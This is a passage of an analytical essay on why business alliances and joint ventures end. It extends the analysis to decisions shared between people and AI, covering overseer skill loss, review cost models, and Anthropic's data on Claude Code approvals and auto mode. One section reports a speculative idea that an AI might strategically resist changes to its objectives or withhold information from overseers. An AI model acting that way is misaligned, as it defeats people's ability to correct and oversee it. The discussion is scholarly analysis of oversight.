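The rate of buyouts and closures left to explain would fall by half if 30 of every 100 ventures were temporary from the start, but would hardly change if only 10 were. Option clauses are rare, which suggests that the share with written plans to end is nearer the lower figure. Unwritten plans and legal requirements could raise the total considerably in some countries and periods. Changes of strategy and falls in demand, which also end businesses with a single owner, would explain part of the remaining rate.

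Hennart, Kim and Zeng found that Japanese parents gave up joint stakes more often than wholly owned subsidiaries. Outside shocks can't explain this difference unless they hit joint ventures harder. Planned buyouts and unwanted partners could explain some of it, because a wholly owned subsidiary has no partner to buy out. The comparison would be fairer if it left out ventures with an option clause or a compulsory partner. If the remaining joint ventures still ended more often than the subsidiaries, a problem with sharing ownership would be a more likely reason.

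## Why do some alliances last for decades?

Some alliances would last for decades even if sharing were unstable. If joint ventures have a median life of ten years and end at a constant rate, a quarter survive for twenty years and one in eight for thirty. The existence of old alliances is therefore weak evidence against drift. It would be better evidence if long-lived alliances had features that short-lived ones lack, and if those features gave the partners a reason to stay.

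### Builders and poultry farmers

In *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations*, Ménard (2004) looked for such features in research on subcontractors, franchises, cooperatives and alliances. He found that partners in these hybrids pool some resources, use contracts that leave room to adjust, and still compete with each other or with other groups. Many hybrids also give a joint body limited authority over the members.

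The longest relationship he mentions, at 37 years, comes from Robert Eccles's 1981 study of 38 home builders. Nearly all of the builders had worked with much the same subcontractors for more than five years. Each contract covered only one project, so a researcher who counted contracts would have recorded dozens of endings while the relationship continued. The builders chose over 80% of their subcontractors by negotiation. They put the remaining work out to bid, mostly among the same firms, to keep some pressure on prices.

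But these relationships are a doubtful example of a durable hybrid. Under the stricter test in Ménard's later review, a builder and a plumber who pool nothing are only trading on a market, no matter how long they work together.

The French poultry industry is a better example. Farmers, processors and retailers share quality labels, which have value only if every member meets the standard. Ménard found three ways of organising these partnerships: a loose network close to a market, a tightly coordinated cooperative system, and a group that was almost a single firm. All three had competed for over twenty years and kept their market shares.

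If one form were clearly cheaper, its members should have taken customers from the others. But growing demand for high-quality poultry may have protected the less efficient groups. Ménard was writing in 2004, so his account can't show whether all three are still operating.

### A body with limited authority

In the 1980s a group of French millers created a brand of high-quality bread. They select the wheat, mill it and supply the flour to the brand's franchised bakers. Some of the millers compete for the same bakers, so each could gain by using cheaper wheat and relying on the others to protect the brand's reputation.

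The millers therefore set up a separate entity that owns the brand, applies the standards, checks quality and monitors the contracts. Each miller still owns its mill and keeps its own profits. Three delegates act as private judges when members disagree. If all three vote yes or no, they cannot tie as the washing company's four directors could by splitting two to two.

A French company that cans vegetables had contracts with thousands of farmers, and monitoring them all was expensive. The farmers formed several organisations to negotiate for them. A joint committee of four delegates from these organisations and two from the company now handles disputes and unexpected changes, and negotiates how to divide the gains.

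Contracts in such groups usually leave a lot open. They may specify quality in detail but let a manager or arbitrator adjust prices within agreed limits. Ménard finds that the joint body tends to have more power when members depend more on each other and face more uncertainty. In his 2021 review, Ménard describes three conditions for a sustainable hybrid:

- The members commit themselves to the joint investment.
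- Each member keeps the returns on whatever it did not pool, and the members have rules for dividing the joint gains.
- The members have a way to enforce their agreement and settle disputes.

These conditions are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from hybrids that were still running. To show that a joint committee helps an alliance last, a researcher would also need to know how many failed alliances had one. Ménard lists the stability of hybrids over time among the questions that still need research.

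He also points out that members who have made only moderate specialised investments may move from one hybrid to another. For example, a baker could leave the millers' brand for a rival brand. Such moves would make the individual group less stable, but would count against the claim that hybrids end in a market or a single firm.

### The self-enforcing bargain

The millers' judges can rule against a member, but they can't make it stay. Members need a reason to obey even when breaking the rules would benefit them in the short run. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) studies promises that no court can enforce, often because an outsider could not verify what happened. Such a promise is self-enforcing if each party expects to lose more from damaging the relationship than it would gain by cheating now.

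In the simplest case, a partner can make a one-time gain G by cheating and then loses L every year, starting a year later. If the partner discounts future money at a yearly rate r, the losses are worth this much today:

L/(1 + r) + L/(1 + r)<sup>2</sup> + L/(1 + r)<sup>3</sup> + … = L/r

The partner therefore has no reason to cheat as long as G ≤ L/r.

Suppose the mine's owner could extract 30 more from the plant's owner by refusing to wash coal during a cold winter. The plant's owner would then stop cooperating on anything the contract doesn't cover, which would cost the mine's owner 4 a year from then on. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of that loss is 4/0.10 = 40, so the mine's owner would lose more by refusing than it gained.

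| Yearly loss after cheating | Discount rate | Chance each year that the alliance ends anyway | Value of the loss today | Does cheating for 30 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 40 | No |
| 4 | 15% | 0 | 26.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 4 | 10% | 7% | 21.9 | Yes |

The last row uses a longer formula, L(1 − h)/(r + h), where h is the chance that the alliance will end in any year for some other reason. A partner that expects the alliance to end soon has less to lose by cheating, so believing that alliances rarely last can make them more likely to end.

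A fixed end date has a similar effect. In the example with a 10% discount rate, cheating becomes profitable once the alliance has fewer than 15 years left. Ménard reports that contracts in hybrids tend to be either long or automatically renewable, and this effect may be one reason why.

The condition has to hold for every partner, so how they divide the gains matters. Suppose each owner could gain 30 by cheating, and their alliance earns them 8 a year more in total than they would earn apart. If they split the 8 equally, each would lose 4 a year by cheating. That future loss is worth 40, so both keep their promises. If one gets 6 and the other gets 2, the second owner's future loss is worth only 20, so it does better by cheating.

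Partners can prevent this by transferring money to one another. In the poultry industry, producers' representatives negotiate with processors and retailers over how to share the gains. Ménard cites a study of the fishing industry, which found that the rules for dividing revenue among the boat's owner, the captain and the crew had been remarkably stable for centuries.

Cheating is also less attractive when a firm has other things to lose. Kogut found that partners with other agreements between them dissolve their ventures less often, which is consistent with this, because a firm that cheats could lose those agreements too. Reputation has the same effect if other firms hear about the cheating and refuse to deal with the firm that cheated.

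### Would one owner keep its promises better?

Baker and colleagues show that a buyout can create a temptation to cheat as well as remove one. Suppose the plant's owner normally pays 40 for a load of coal and promises a bonus of 10 if the coal is unusually clean. Both sides can see how clean it is, but neither could prove it in court. Other buyers would pay 44 for the clean coal.

If the mine is independent, its owner can respond to a broken promise by selling the load elsewhere. The plant's owner then has to pay at least 44 for the coal, so refusing to pay the bonus saves at most 6. If the plant's owner has bought the mine, it already owns the coal and saves the full 10 by refusing. Suppose a broken promise would lead to losses worth 8 today, whoever owns the mine. The plant's owner would then keep its promise to an independent mine but break it to a mine it owned.

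One disadvantage of independence is that the mine's owner has a reason to spend money on pleasing other buyers, even if the plant gains nothing from it, because a better outside offer strengthens the owner's bargaining position. Baker and colleagues also find that a single owner is better when supply prices vary widely, because large price swings make independent firms more tempted to break their promises.

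In the model, therefore, some partners have reason to stay separate permanently, while others have reason to merge. But it describes a supplier and a customer, and Baker and colleagues only suggest how it might apply to joint ventures. They also leave out deadlock, which could make a joint venture more expensive even if both partners were completely honest.

### Trust, experience and selection

Managers often credit trust when an alliance lasts. People who trust their partners may refuse to cheat even when G is greater than L/r, but a successful alliance can also create trust. Economists disagree about whether trust is more than a calculation that cheating would be unprofitable.

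Selection could make trust look more important than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 new alliances, 50 have well-matched partners and 50 have badly matched ones. Managers rate trust at 6 out of 7 in the first group and 3 in the second. Each year 5% of the well-matched alliances and 25% of the badly matched ones end, and trust itself has no effect on which ones do.

| | Well matched | Badly matched | Average trust |
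|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 4.5 |
| After ten years | 30 | 3 | 5.7 |

Partners in the surviving alliances trust each other more, on average, than partners in the original group did, although trust did not grow in any alliance or keep any of them going.

Selection can also begin before an alliance forms. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012) says that firms prefer partners they have worked with before, partly because they know more about those partners' motives and commitment. A firm is unlikely to choose a partner that cheated it last time. Repeat partnerships could therefore last longer than others because the firms have already rejected bad partners, even if the remaining partners feel no differently about each other than before.

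The evidence on experience has a similar weakness. *Building Firm Capabilities Through Learning* (Kale and Singh, 2007) surveyed American firms about how they learn to manage alliances. Some firms debrief their alliance managers, write guidelines and arrange for managers to share advice. Hewlett-Packard, for example, developed 40 templates to help managers make decisions at each stage of an alliance.

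Firms that did more of this had more success with their alliances overall, as did firms with a department for managing alliances. Kale and Singh found that part of the department's benefit came through the learning process. They also cite earlier research suggesting that such a department may matter far more than the number of alliances a firm has had. If so, experience helps mainly when a firm tries to learn from it.

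But a firm with successful alliances has more reason to pay for a department to manage them, so the success could have come before the department. In addition, Kale and Singh measured success rather than how long alliances lasted, and a successful alliance can be short.

A stronger test would measure trust at the start of many alliances and then see whether those with more trust lasted longer, comparing only alliances whose partners were equally well matched and earned similar profits. Researchers could also study managers' retirements. If personal trust holds alliances together, they should end more often after managers who deal with the partner retire than after managers who have little contact with it retire.

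### Partners who mean well but cannot coordinate

Even completely trustworthy partners can fail to work together. Gulati and colleagues distinguish cooperation from coordination. Partners cooperate when they contribute what they agreed and take only their agreed share. They coordinate when they fit their actions together so that the joint work succeeds.

Suppose the plant closes for repairs every June and the mine closes every July. The washing line stands idle for two months instead of one. Neither owner has cheated, so more trust wouldn't help. Both would gladly close in the same month if they noticed the problem, and a shared calendar would make it visible.

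Gulati and colleagues give several reasons for such failures. People who divide a job into parts tend to underestimate how much the parts depend on each other. Staff from different companies or countries may use different methods and disagree about which problems matter. A company may also agree to a change but be unable to make it quickly because its equipment and routines suit the old way.

Formal procedures and a common technical language can prevent some of these failures. Preventing others takes managers who know both companies and can deal with a problem as soon as it appears. According to Ménard, regulation stopped American freight railways and their customers from coordinating through contracts, so they relied on experienced managers instead.

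Poor coordination can also weaken cooperation. In the earlier example, the mine's owner would lose 4 a year by cheating, a loss worth 40 today at a discount rate of 10%. If scheduling mistakes reduce the owner's gains from the alliance by 1.5 a year, it would lose only 2.5 a year by cheating. That loss is worth 25 today, which is less than the 30 it would gain by cheating. A researcher studying the break-up might blame dishonesty, although the partners had kept their promises until the mistakes made the alliance less valuable.

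A single owner has some advantage here because it can order the mine and the plant to close in the same month. But somebody must first notice the clash, and large firms also divide work badly. Gulati and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on dishonesty and conflicts of interest and neglected coordination. They review other research and do not estimate how many alliances end because of poor coordination.

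### Switching back and forth

A buyout may not end shared ownership for good, because the buyer could later sell part of the business and find another partner. Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger argue in *Being Efficiently Fickle* (2002) that switching between forms of organisation can be efficient even if outside conditions stay the same. They assume that a firm has only a few distinct forms to choose from and that the result it wants lies between what two of them produce.

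For example, a company may want its engineers to coordinate closely but also to take the initiative. A central department encourages coordination, and independent units encourage initiative. Suppose the engineers' habits are measured on a scale from 0, for those of a central department, to 1, for those of independent units, and the company wants them at 0.5. Each year after a reorganisation, the habits move a fifth of the remaining distance toward the new structure's end of the scale.

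If the company switches every two years, its engineers' habits settle into a cycle between 0.39 and 0.61. If it switches every ten years, they swing between about 0.10 and 0.90. If habits changed at once, they would jump between 0 and 1 and never be near the middle. Slow change is therefore useful, although managers usually regard it as a problem. But each reorganisation costs money and disrupts work, so very frequent switching would also be a mistake.

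Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012), in *Sailing into the Wind*, compared this kind of switching with pursuing two aims at once, such as developing new products and improving old ones. They examined well-known cases and concluded that switching may improve performance in the long run. They also found that doing both at once can help within each longer phase. But well-known cases may be unusual, so they don't show how often switching works.

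Firms would not need to switch if a hybrid reliably produced the middle result, so the theory applies best where they have no suitable hybrid or find it too expensive. Under the theory, some buyouts may also be only one stage in a cycle, in which case a high buyout rate would not mean that sharing was disappearing.

Researchers would have to follow the business instead of the alliance to tell a cycle from one-way drift. Suppose that each year 7% of shared businesses come under one owner, and a fraction b of single-owner businesses become shared again. The proportion that are shared eventually settles at b/(0.07 + b). If b is zero, sharing disappears. If b is 3.5%, a third of the businesses are shared, and if b is 7%, half are. The buyout rate is the same in all three cases, so a study that stops at the buyout cannot distinguish them.

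Timing would help identify why firms switch. If they switch for the reason Nickerson and Zenger describe, they should do so repeatedly, even when costs, demand and laws have not changed. If they return to sharing only after a new technology or a change in the law, the cost model explains the switch at least as well.

In the Portuguese data, some firms went from full foreign ownership to a joint venture and back again. This could be part of a cycle, or the foreign owner may have tried a partner once, been disappointed and never shared ownership again.

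## Which of these pressures could act on decisions shared between people and AI?

In a mixed human-AI regime, an AI system makes or proposes some decisions and people make, approve or can reverse others. Here are three examples:

- Advice: a radiologist sees a program's estimate that a scan shows pneumonia, then makes the diagnosis herself.
- Approval: a programmer lets an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, change her company's software, but only after she accepts each change.
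- Exceptions: a social media company lets a program remove posts that plainly break its rules, and employees decide the doubtful cases.

An organisation can end shared decision-making by letting the AI decide everything without review, which corresponds to integration, or by having people do all the work again, which roughly corresponds to dissolution. But a pressure that ends joint ventures matters here only if its cause is also present when one partner is software.

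### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a badly specified AI objective to an incomplete contract. Designers often train an AI with a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. If they reward a robot only for moving boxes, it will ignore a vase in its path. A person paid by the box would normally walk around the vase, because custom and law fill the gaps in the contract.

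The reasons for the gaps are similar too. Neither people who write contracts nor people who design rewards can think of everything. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify them, and some goals are useless as rewards because no known method can teach them to a machine. Both groups may also leave a gap on purpose, planning to fill it when they know more.

This comparison is about the difference between what people asked for and what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not claim that people and AI systems tend to stop sharing decisions, so that claim needs separate support. An incomplete objective could even be a reason to keep sharing decisions, since a person who reviews the robot's route can point out the vase. Gaps in a contract unsettle an alliance mainly because two owners with separate profits then have to bargain over those gaps.

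### Waiting for approval

Requiring approvals delays an AI agent much as mutual consent delays a hybrid, since the agent can't continue until a person answers. Suppose an agent needs 30 approvals to finish a task, works for one minute before each, and waits four minutes for each answer. The task takes 150 minutes, and the agent spends 120 of them waiting. If a new version works ten times as fast, the task still takes 123 minutes.

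The faster the AI gets, the more of its potential speed the organisation loses by waiting for a person. This creates pressure toward automation rather than hand work, which would presumably be slower still. The pressure acts mainly on approval regimes, because in an exceptions regime most cases never wait for anyone.

The programmer can refuse a change, but the agent has no right to refuse new instructions, so the two don't bargain over who gains. The organisation can also shorten the wait while still requiring the programmer's consent. If the agent completes ten steps at a time and the programmer reviews them together, the original task takes 42 minutes. She then sees related changes side by side, but she can no longer stop a mistake at the first step.

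### When overseers lose practice

Something like a learning race could happen if an AI system improves while the people who oversee it get worse at the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators are least prepared to step in when they most need to, because they practise less and know less about what is going on as the automated system becomes able to do more.

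*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this irony applies to AI agents. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, its tools and many intermediate results, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read them. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Newcomers may never acquire the skill to notice a mistake.

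Their paper argues for a position and draws on earlier research into automation, early studies of AI use and programmers' own accounts, with no new experiment. More direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. It also measured how well doctors worked unaided, which may differ from how well they check an AI's suggestions.

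Decisions shared between people and AI only partly resemble a learning race. A manufacturer that learns to sell from its distributor doesn't usually make the distributor forget how, but overseers can lose skill through disuse even if the AI learns nothing from them. The AI can also improve because its supplier trained a new version elsewhere. A partner that has learned enough can end an alliance itself, but with AI, somebody in the organisation has to decide that the overseers are no longer worth their cost.

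The overseers' decline could directly affect what the AI learns, because developers may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train it on them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training could reward those summaries and make the next round of review even weaker. They describe this loop as possible and do not measure how often it occurs.

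They also list ways to keep reviewers alert. A reviewer can write down her own answer before she sees the AI's. Her employer can plant known errors to see whether she catches them, move her between tasks, and have her regularly do the work without AI. These measures could in principle prevent skill loss, but most take time, and people may dislike them.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference might make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Another objection is that better-designed AI will make oversight unnecessary. If so, that would be a reason to expect full automation.

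### How weaker review squeezes the middle

Suppose that doing a task by hand costs 10 and reviewing an AI's work costs 2. The AI errs in 2% of cases, each uncaught error costs E, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors. To keep the example simple, assume that people make no errors by hand and that running the AI and fixing a caught error cost nothing. The average cost per task is then:

- By hand: 10
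- Shared, with review: 2 + 0.02 × (1 − c) × E
- Fully automated: 0.02 × E

| Cost of an error | Errors caught | By hand | Shared | Automated | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 10 | 2.8 | 4 | Shared |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10 | 6 | 20 | Shared |
| 200 | 40% | 10 | 4.4 | 4 | Automated |
| 1,000 | 40% | 10 | 14 | 20 | By hand |

When reviewers catch 80% of errors, sharing is cheapest in both cases. When they catch only 40%, it is cheapest in neither, because cheap errors are no longer worth looking for and expensive ones slip through too often. Sharing is cheapest when the cost of an error, E, is between 100/c and 400/(1 − c), where c is the fraction of errors that reviewers catch. That range runs from 125 to 2,000 if reviewers catch 80% of errors and from 250 to about 667 if they catch 40%, and it disappears if they catch 20%. Weaker review therefore narrows the range from both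 ends, as disturbances do in the cost model of alliances.

The example assumes that people can still do the task by hand for 10. Reviewers who have lost practice may no longer be able to. Suppose hand work costs 16 because people are slower and make mistakes. At an error cost of 1,000 and a catch rate of 40%, sharing is then cheapest again, at 14. The organisation would keep sharing despite the poor review because the alternatives would cost more. Skill loss is therefore a weaker pressure toward hand work than the table implies.

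Improvements in the AI push only towards automation. If its error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and each error costs 1,000, automation costs an average of 2 per decision. Sharing costs 2.4 even if reviewers still catch 80% of errors, because the review costs 2 and the missed errors cost 0.4. An organisation could therefore stop reviewing even though nobody had lost any skill.

The measures that keep reviewers alert can also be too expensive. Suppose they restore the catch rate from 40% to 80% but raise the cost of review from 2 to 5. When an error costs 1,000, sharing then costs 9, which is still less than hand work. When an error costs 200, sharing costs 5.8 while automation costs 4, so the extra care would be worthwhile only in high-stakes work.

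### Approval as a trial

Like a joint venture with a planned buyout, a requirement that people approve an AI's actions may be meant to end. An organisation might review every action at first to find out how reliable the AI is, intending to stop once it is satisfied, for example after 150 actions in a row without an error. An AI that errs on 2% of its actions would have only about a 5% chance of passing that test, since 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 0.05.

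But reviewers can count only the errors they notice. If they notice 40%, the AI seems to err 0.8% of the time, and its chance of passing rises to about 30%. Weak review could therefore end the trial too soon. If review is good, the move to automation is the end of a successful test. Like ABB's planned purchase, it would not be evidence that sharing was flawed.

### Hold-up, deadlock and buyouts

Deadlock is unlikely, because the company that uses an AI agent can usually change the agent's permissions, replace it or switch it off without its consent. If a programmer and an agent disagree about a change, the programmer decides. Nobody can buy the AI out, because it owns no share. The company also does not face quite the same problem that Oticon's managers had with selective intervention, because software does not lose motivation when somebody overrules it.

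Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider AI systems that might act strategically to resist changes to their objectives. They suggest that people might have to "buy out" such a system by giving it an incentive to accept a new objective. They also draw on a model of employment in which employees have more reason to gather information when their boss stays uninformed and so can't easily interfere. By analogy, an AI that expected people to overrule it might have less reason to tell them what they need to know. The relationship would then be much more like one between partners, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these implications speculative.

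Hold-up is more realistic if the other party is the AI's supplier. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, examines companies that use AI agents to write their own business software instead of buying it. Klotz classifies this arrangement as a hybrid, not pure hierarchy, because the company owns the code but still depends on an outside firm for the AI. If a company has built its tests and working methods around one supplier's AI, that supplier could raise its price.

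The company might then switch suppliers, or write more of its software by hand. The AI's supplier could also train on the corrections that the company's programmers make, if the contract allows it, which would be a form of appropriation. But these pressures act on the contract between two firms, and they could arise whether or not anyone reviewed the AI's work. A fully automated company would probably be more exposed to them, because it would have fewer people who could take over the AI's work.

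Outside rules can also affect whether decisions stay shared. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company may keep a reviewer it would rather do without. The survival of such an arrangement wouldn't show that sharing works well. As with compulsory local partners, its end after a change in the law would be weak evidence about arrangements that companies choose freely.

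### Does adding a person improve the decision?

An organisation would have a reason to keep both people and AI involved in decisions if they decided better together than either did alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of many earlier experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made a decision. Combinations did better in tasks where people created something, such as a text.

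AI advice can improve people's decisions even when this result holds. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases, an AI in 90%, and the doctor with the AI's advice in 85%. The advice helps the doctor a great deal, but the hospital would get more correct diagnoses from the AI alone. The experiments used systems that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence about how people use advice than about which party is more accurate today.

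A 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues suggests one reason for the losses. According to the summary in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances because the radiologists combined the predictions imperfectly with their own information. One such mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence.

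Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If we know only that one of them flagged a patient, the chance that she is ill is 6.5%. If both flagged her using separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the AI read the same scan in the same way as the doctor, its agreement adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated the two judgments as independent would believe it was 83%.

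Amin and colleagues built a model of this mistake. In it, λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The amounts of evidence in the person's prior knowledge, the person's new information and the AI's signal are τ<sub>0</sub>, τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub>, and T is their sum. The expected errors are:

- Person alone: 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)
- AI alone: 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>)
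- Person with the AI's advice: 1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T<sup>2</sup>

The last term is the penalty for overlap, part of which comes from counting the same evidence twice. If τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are both 1, an AI with a τ<sub>A</sub> of 1 is as good as the person. The table shows which arrangement has the smallest error as the AI improves.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Sharing is best | AI alone is best |
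|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | τ<sub>A</sub> below 1.55 | τ<sub>A</sub> above 1.55 |
| 67% | τ<sub>A</sub> below 0.68 | τ<sub>A</sub> from 0.68 to 1.10 | τ<sub>A</sub> above 1.10 |
| 85% | τ<sub>A</sub> below 1 | Never | τ<sub>A</sub> above 1 |

The organisation should go straight from the person to the AI if the overlap is high, but if it is lower, the two should share decisions until the AI is good enough to do better alone. Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This is the closest the AI literature comes to the causal claim about alliances, because the pressure comes from how the two parties combine their information.

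This result depends heavily on the mistake, however. In the model, a person who had any evidence of her own and used the advice ideally would always be more accurate than the AI alone. Training people to use the advice better, or giving doctors a screen that separates the AI's information from their own, would therefore prolong the shared stage. The overlap could also change if the AI gained access to new kinds of data. But the model includes only accuracy, and a person who improved the decision slightly might still cost more than the improvement was worth. An organisation could therefore automate even if she used the advice ideally.

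### Dividing the cases

The radiologist and the program both contribute to each diagnosis, whereas in the social media company the program decides some cases and employees decide others. When the program handles a case alone, no employee has to combine her judgement with the program's, so she can't count the same evidence twice. But a person or a rule still has to assign the cases.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, compare such a division with methods that use a formula to combine both parties' answers. They find that common formulas lose some of what a calibrated person knows, because they use only her answer and not how sure she was. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

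They tested one formula on nearly 29,000 classifications of images by 145 people. The people and the program saw the same images, and the best-calibrated version of the program never gave the best combined result. In another test, the program saw pictures of skin lesions, while a simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location. The best-calibrated version did give the best combined result in that test. This fits the model by Amin and colleagues, in which a person adds most when she knows things the AI does not, though the second test used no real people.

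Dividing the cases between the person and the program avoids the merging problem but requires a good routing rule. The ideal rule sends a case to the person whenever she is more likely than the program to be right. It therefore has to predict when she will be right, and the more expert she is, the more detailed that prediction has to be. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a rule this good may contain so much of her knowledge that she is no longer needed. Shared decision-making could plausibly undermine itself in this way, which resembles a learning race more closely than skill loss does.

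But the rule can't use information it never receives. Suppose a program is right in 90% of one kind of case. A doctor is right in 97% of them if the patient has mentioned a particular symptom to her, which half of patients do, and in 70% otherwise. If the rule has no record of the conversation, it can use only her average of 83.5%, so it sends every case to the program and 90% come out right. With a record of who had mentioned the symptom, it could send those patients to the doctor and 93.5% would come out right. A hospital without that record would get fewer cases right by automating them all, although its own figures would seem to favour doing so. One remedy is to let the doctor choose which cases to hand over.

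*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who choose which decisions to hand to an AI and don't review what it then does. For example, a traveller might let an AI agent book her holidays but book business trips herself, because her employer's rules are complicated. The agent's designer can then ignore business trips and make the agent better at booking holidays.

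In one of the paper's numerical examples, a person can distinguish four kinds of case and the program can distinguish four others, which gives sixteen combinations. The person finds one of her four kinds easy. When she handles every case alone, her average squared error is 204. The table compares a program designed for all the cases with one designed only for the three kinds she finds hard.

| Program | Error if it handles every case | Error if the person keeps the easy kind |
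|---|---|---|
| Designed for all cases | 202 | 54.5 |
| Designed for the three hard kinds | 268 | 5.3 |

The specialised program performs worse than the general program when used alone, but far better when paired with a person. An organisation using it would have little reason to automate fully, since the error would rise from 5.3 to 268, or to 202 if it switched to the general program. The Japanese-European joint ventures that followed cooperative specialisation had a similar reason to continue. Specialisation could therefore sustain a mixed regime, and its effect is strongest where the person and the program are good at different things.

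This is harder to achieve than the example suggests. The person has to know which cases the program handles better, and she may learn this only from experience. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best possible program is computationally hard in general. A designer could instead watch which cases people hand over, improve the program for those, and repeat. This method often worked well in their simulations, but it can stop at a division of cases that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better. For instance, if people never use the program for business trips, its designer has no reason to improve how it handles them.

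## Are shared human-AI decisions moving toward automation or back to people?

Weak review and better AI could push organisations toward automation, while specialisation could keep people involved. The evidence so far on which pressure is stronger comes mostly from individual cases. In some, an AI system has taken over decisions that people used to make or approve. In others, people have taken decisions back or continued to share them with AI.

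An arrangement in which people and AI share decisions can shift far toward either one without ending. If a social media company's employees decided what to do with 30% of doubtful posts last year and 5% this year, the company has moved toward automation, but people and AI still share the decisions.

### Coding agents

The best records of movement toward automation come from coding agents, because their makers can count how often people approve or interrupt them. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed its settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new users with experienced ones. A turn here is the agent's work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

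| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

The new users in the top row had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and the experienced users had completed about 750. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, so these users still knew things the agent did not.

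But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. A low interruption rate could come from attentive users who find little to correct or from users who aren't paying attention. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Part of the rise in automatic approval could come from people who approve automatically being more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 15 of those 20 and 20 of those 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval rises from 20% to 43%, although nobody changed their habits. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests growing trust, and adds that some users may have been adjusting the settings to their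 taste.

The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. But the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users was doubling at the time, and new users who approve each step can hide a trend among existing users.

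Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, which is consistent with the pressure that waiting for approval creates. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

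Claude Code also returns some decisions to people unprompted. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. If the agent stops at the right moments, a person can make the important choices without approving every action. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

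### A new default

Anthropic introduced another way to reduce approvals in the spring of 2026. In "auto mode", a program called a classifier labels each action safe or risky before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as an optional "middle path" between approving everything and skipping all checks.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who had already set a different mode kept it, and large business customers initially had to opt in. In late October, Anthropic said that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans.

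Anthropic's main evidence that many users approved permission prompts by reflex is that they approved 97% of them. But a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were harmless, and Anthropic agrees that most prompts were probably routine. Still, many users chose not to review every action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

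Users were much more demanding when Claude Code showed them a plan for the whole task, and they rejected 39% of the plans. A plan comes up once and contains choices the user cares about, while permission prompts can come up hundreds of times a day. People may therefore be able to share decisions with an agent for longer if they review a few large choices instead of many small ones.

Anthropic also reports that its automated check was better than human reviewers at stopping dangerous actions in its tests. The company sells Claude Code and gains if customers trust it with longer tasks, so confirmation from independent researchers would be stronger evidence.

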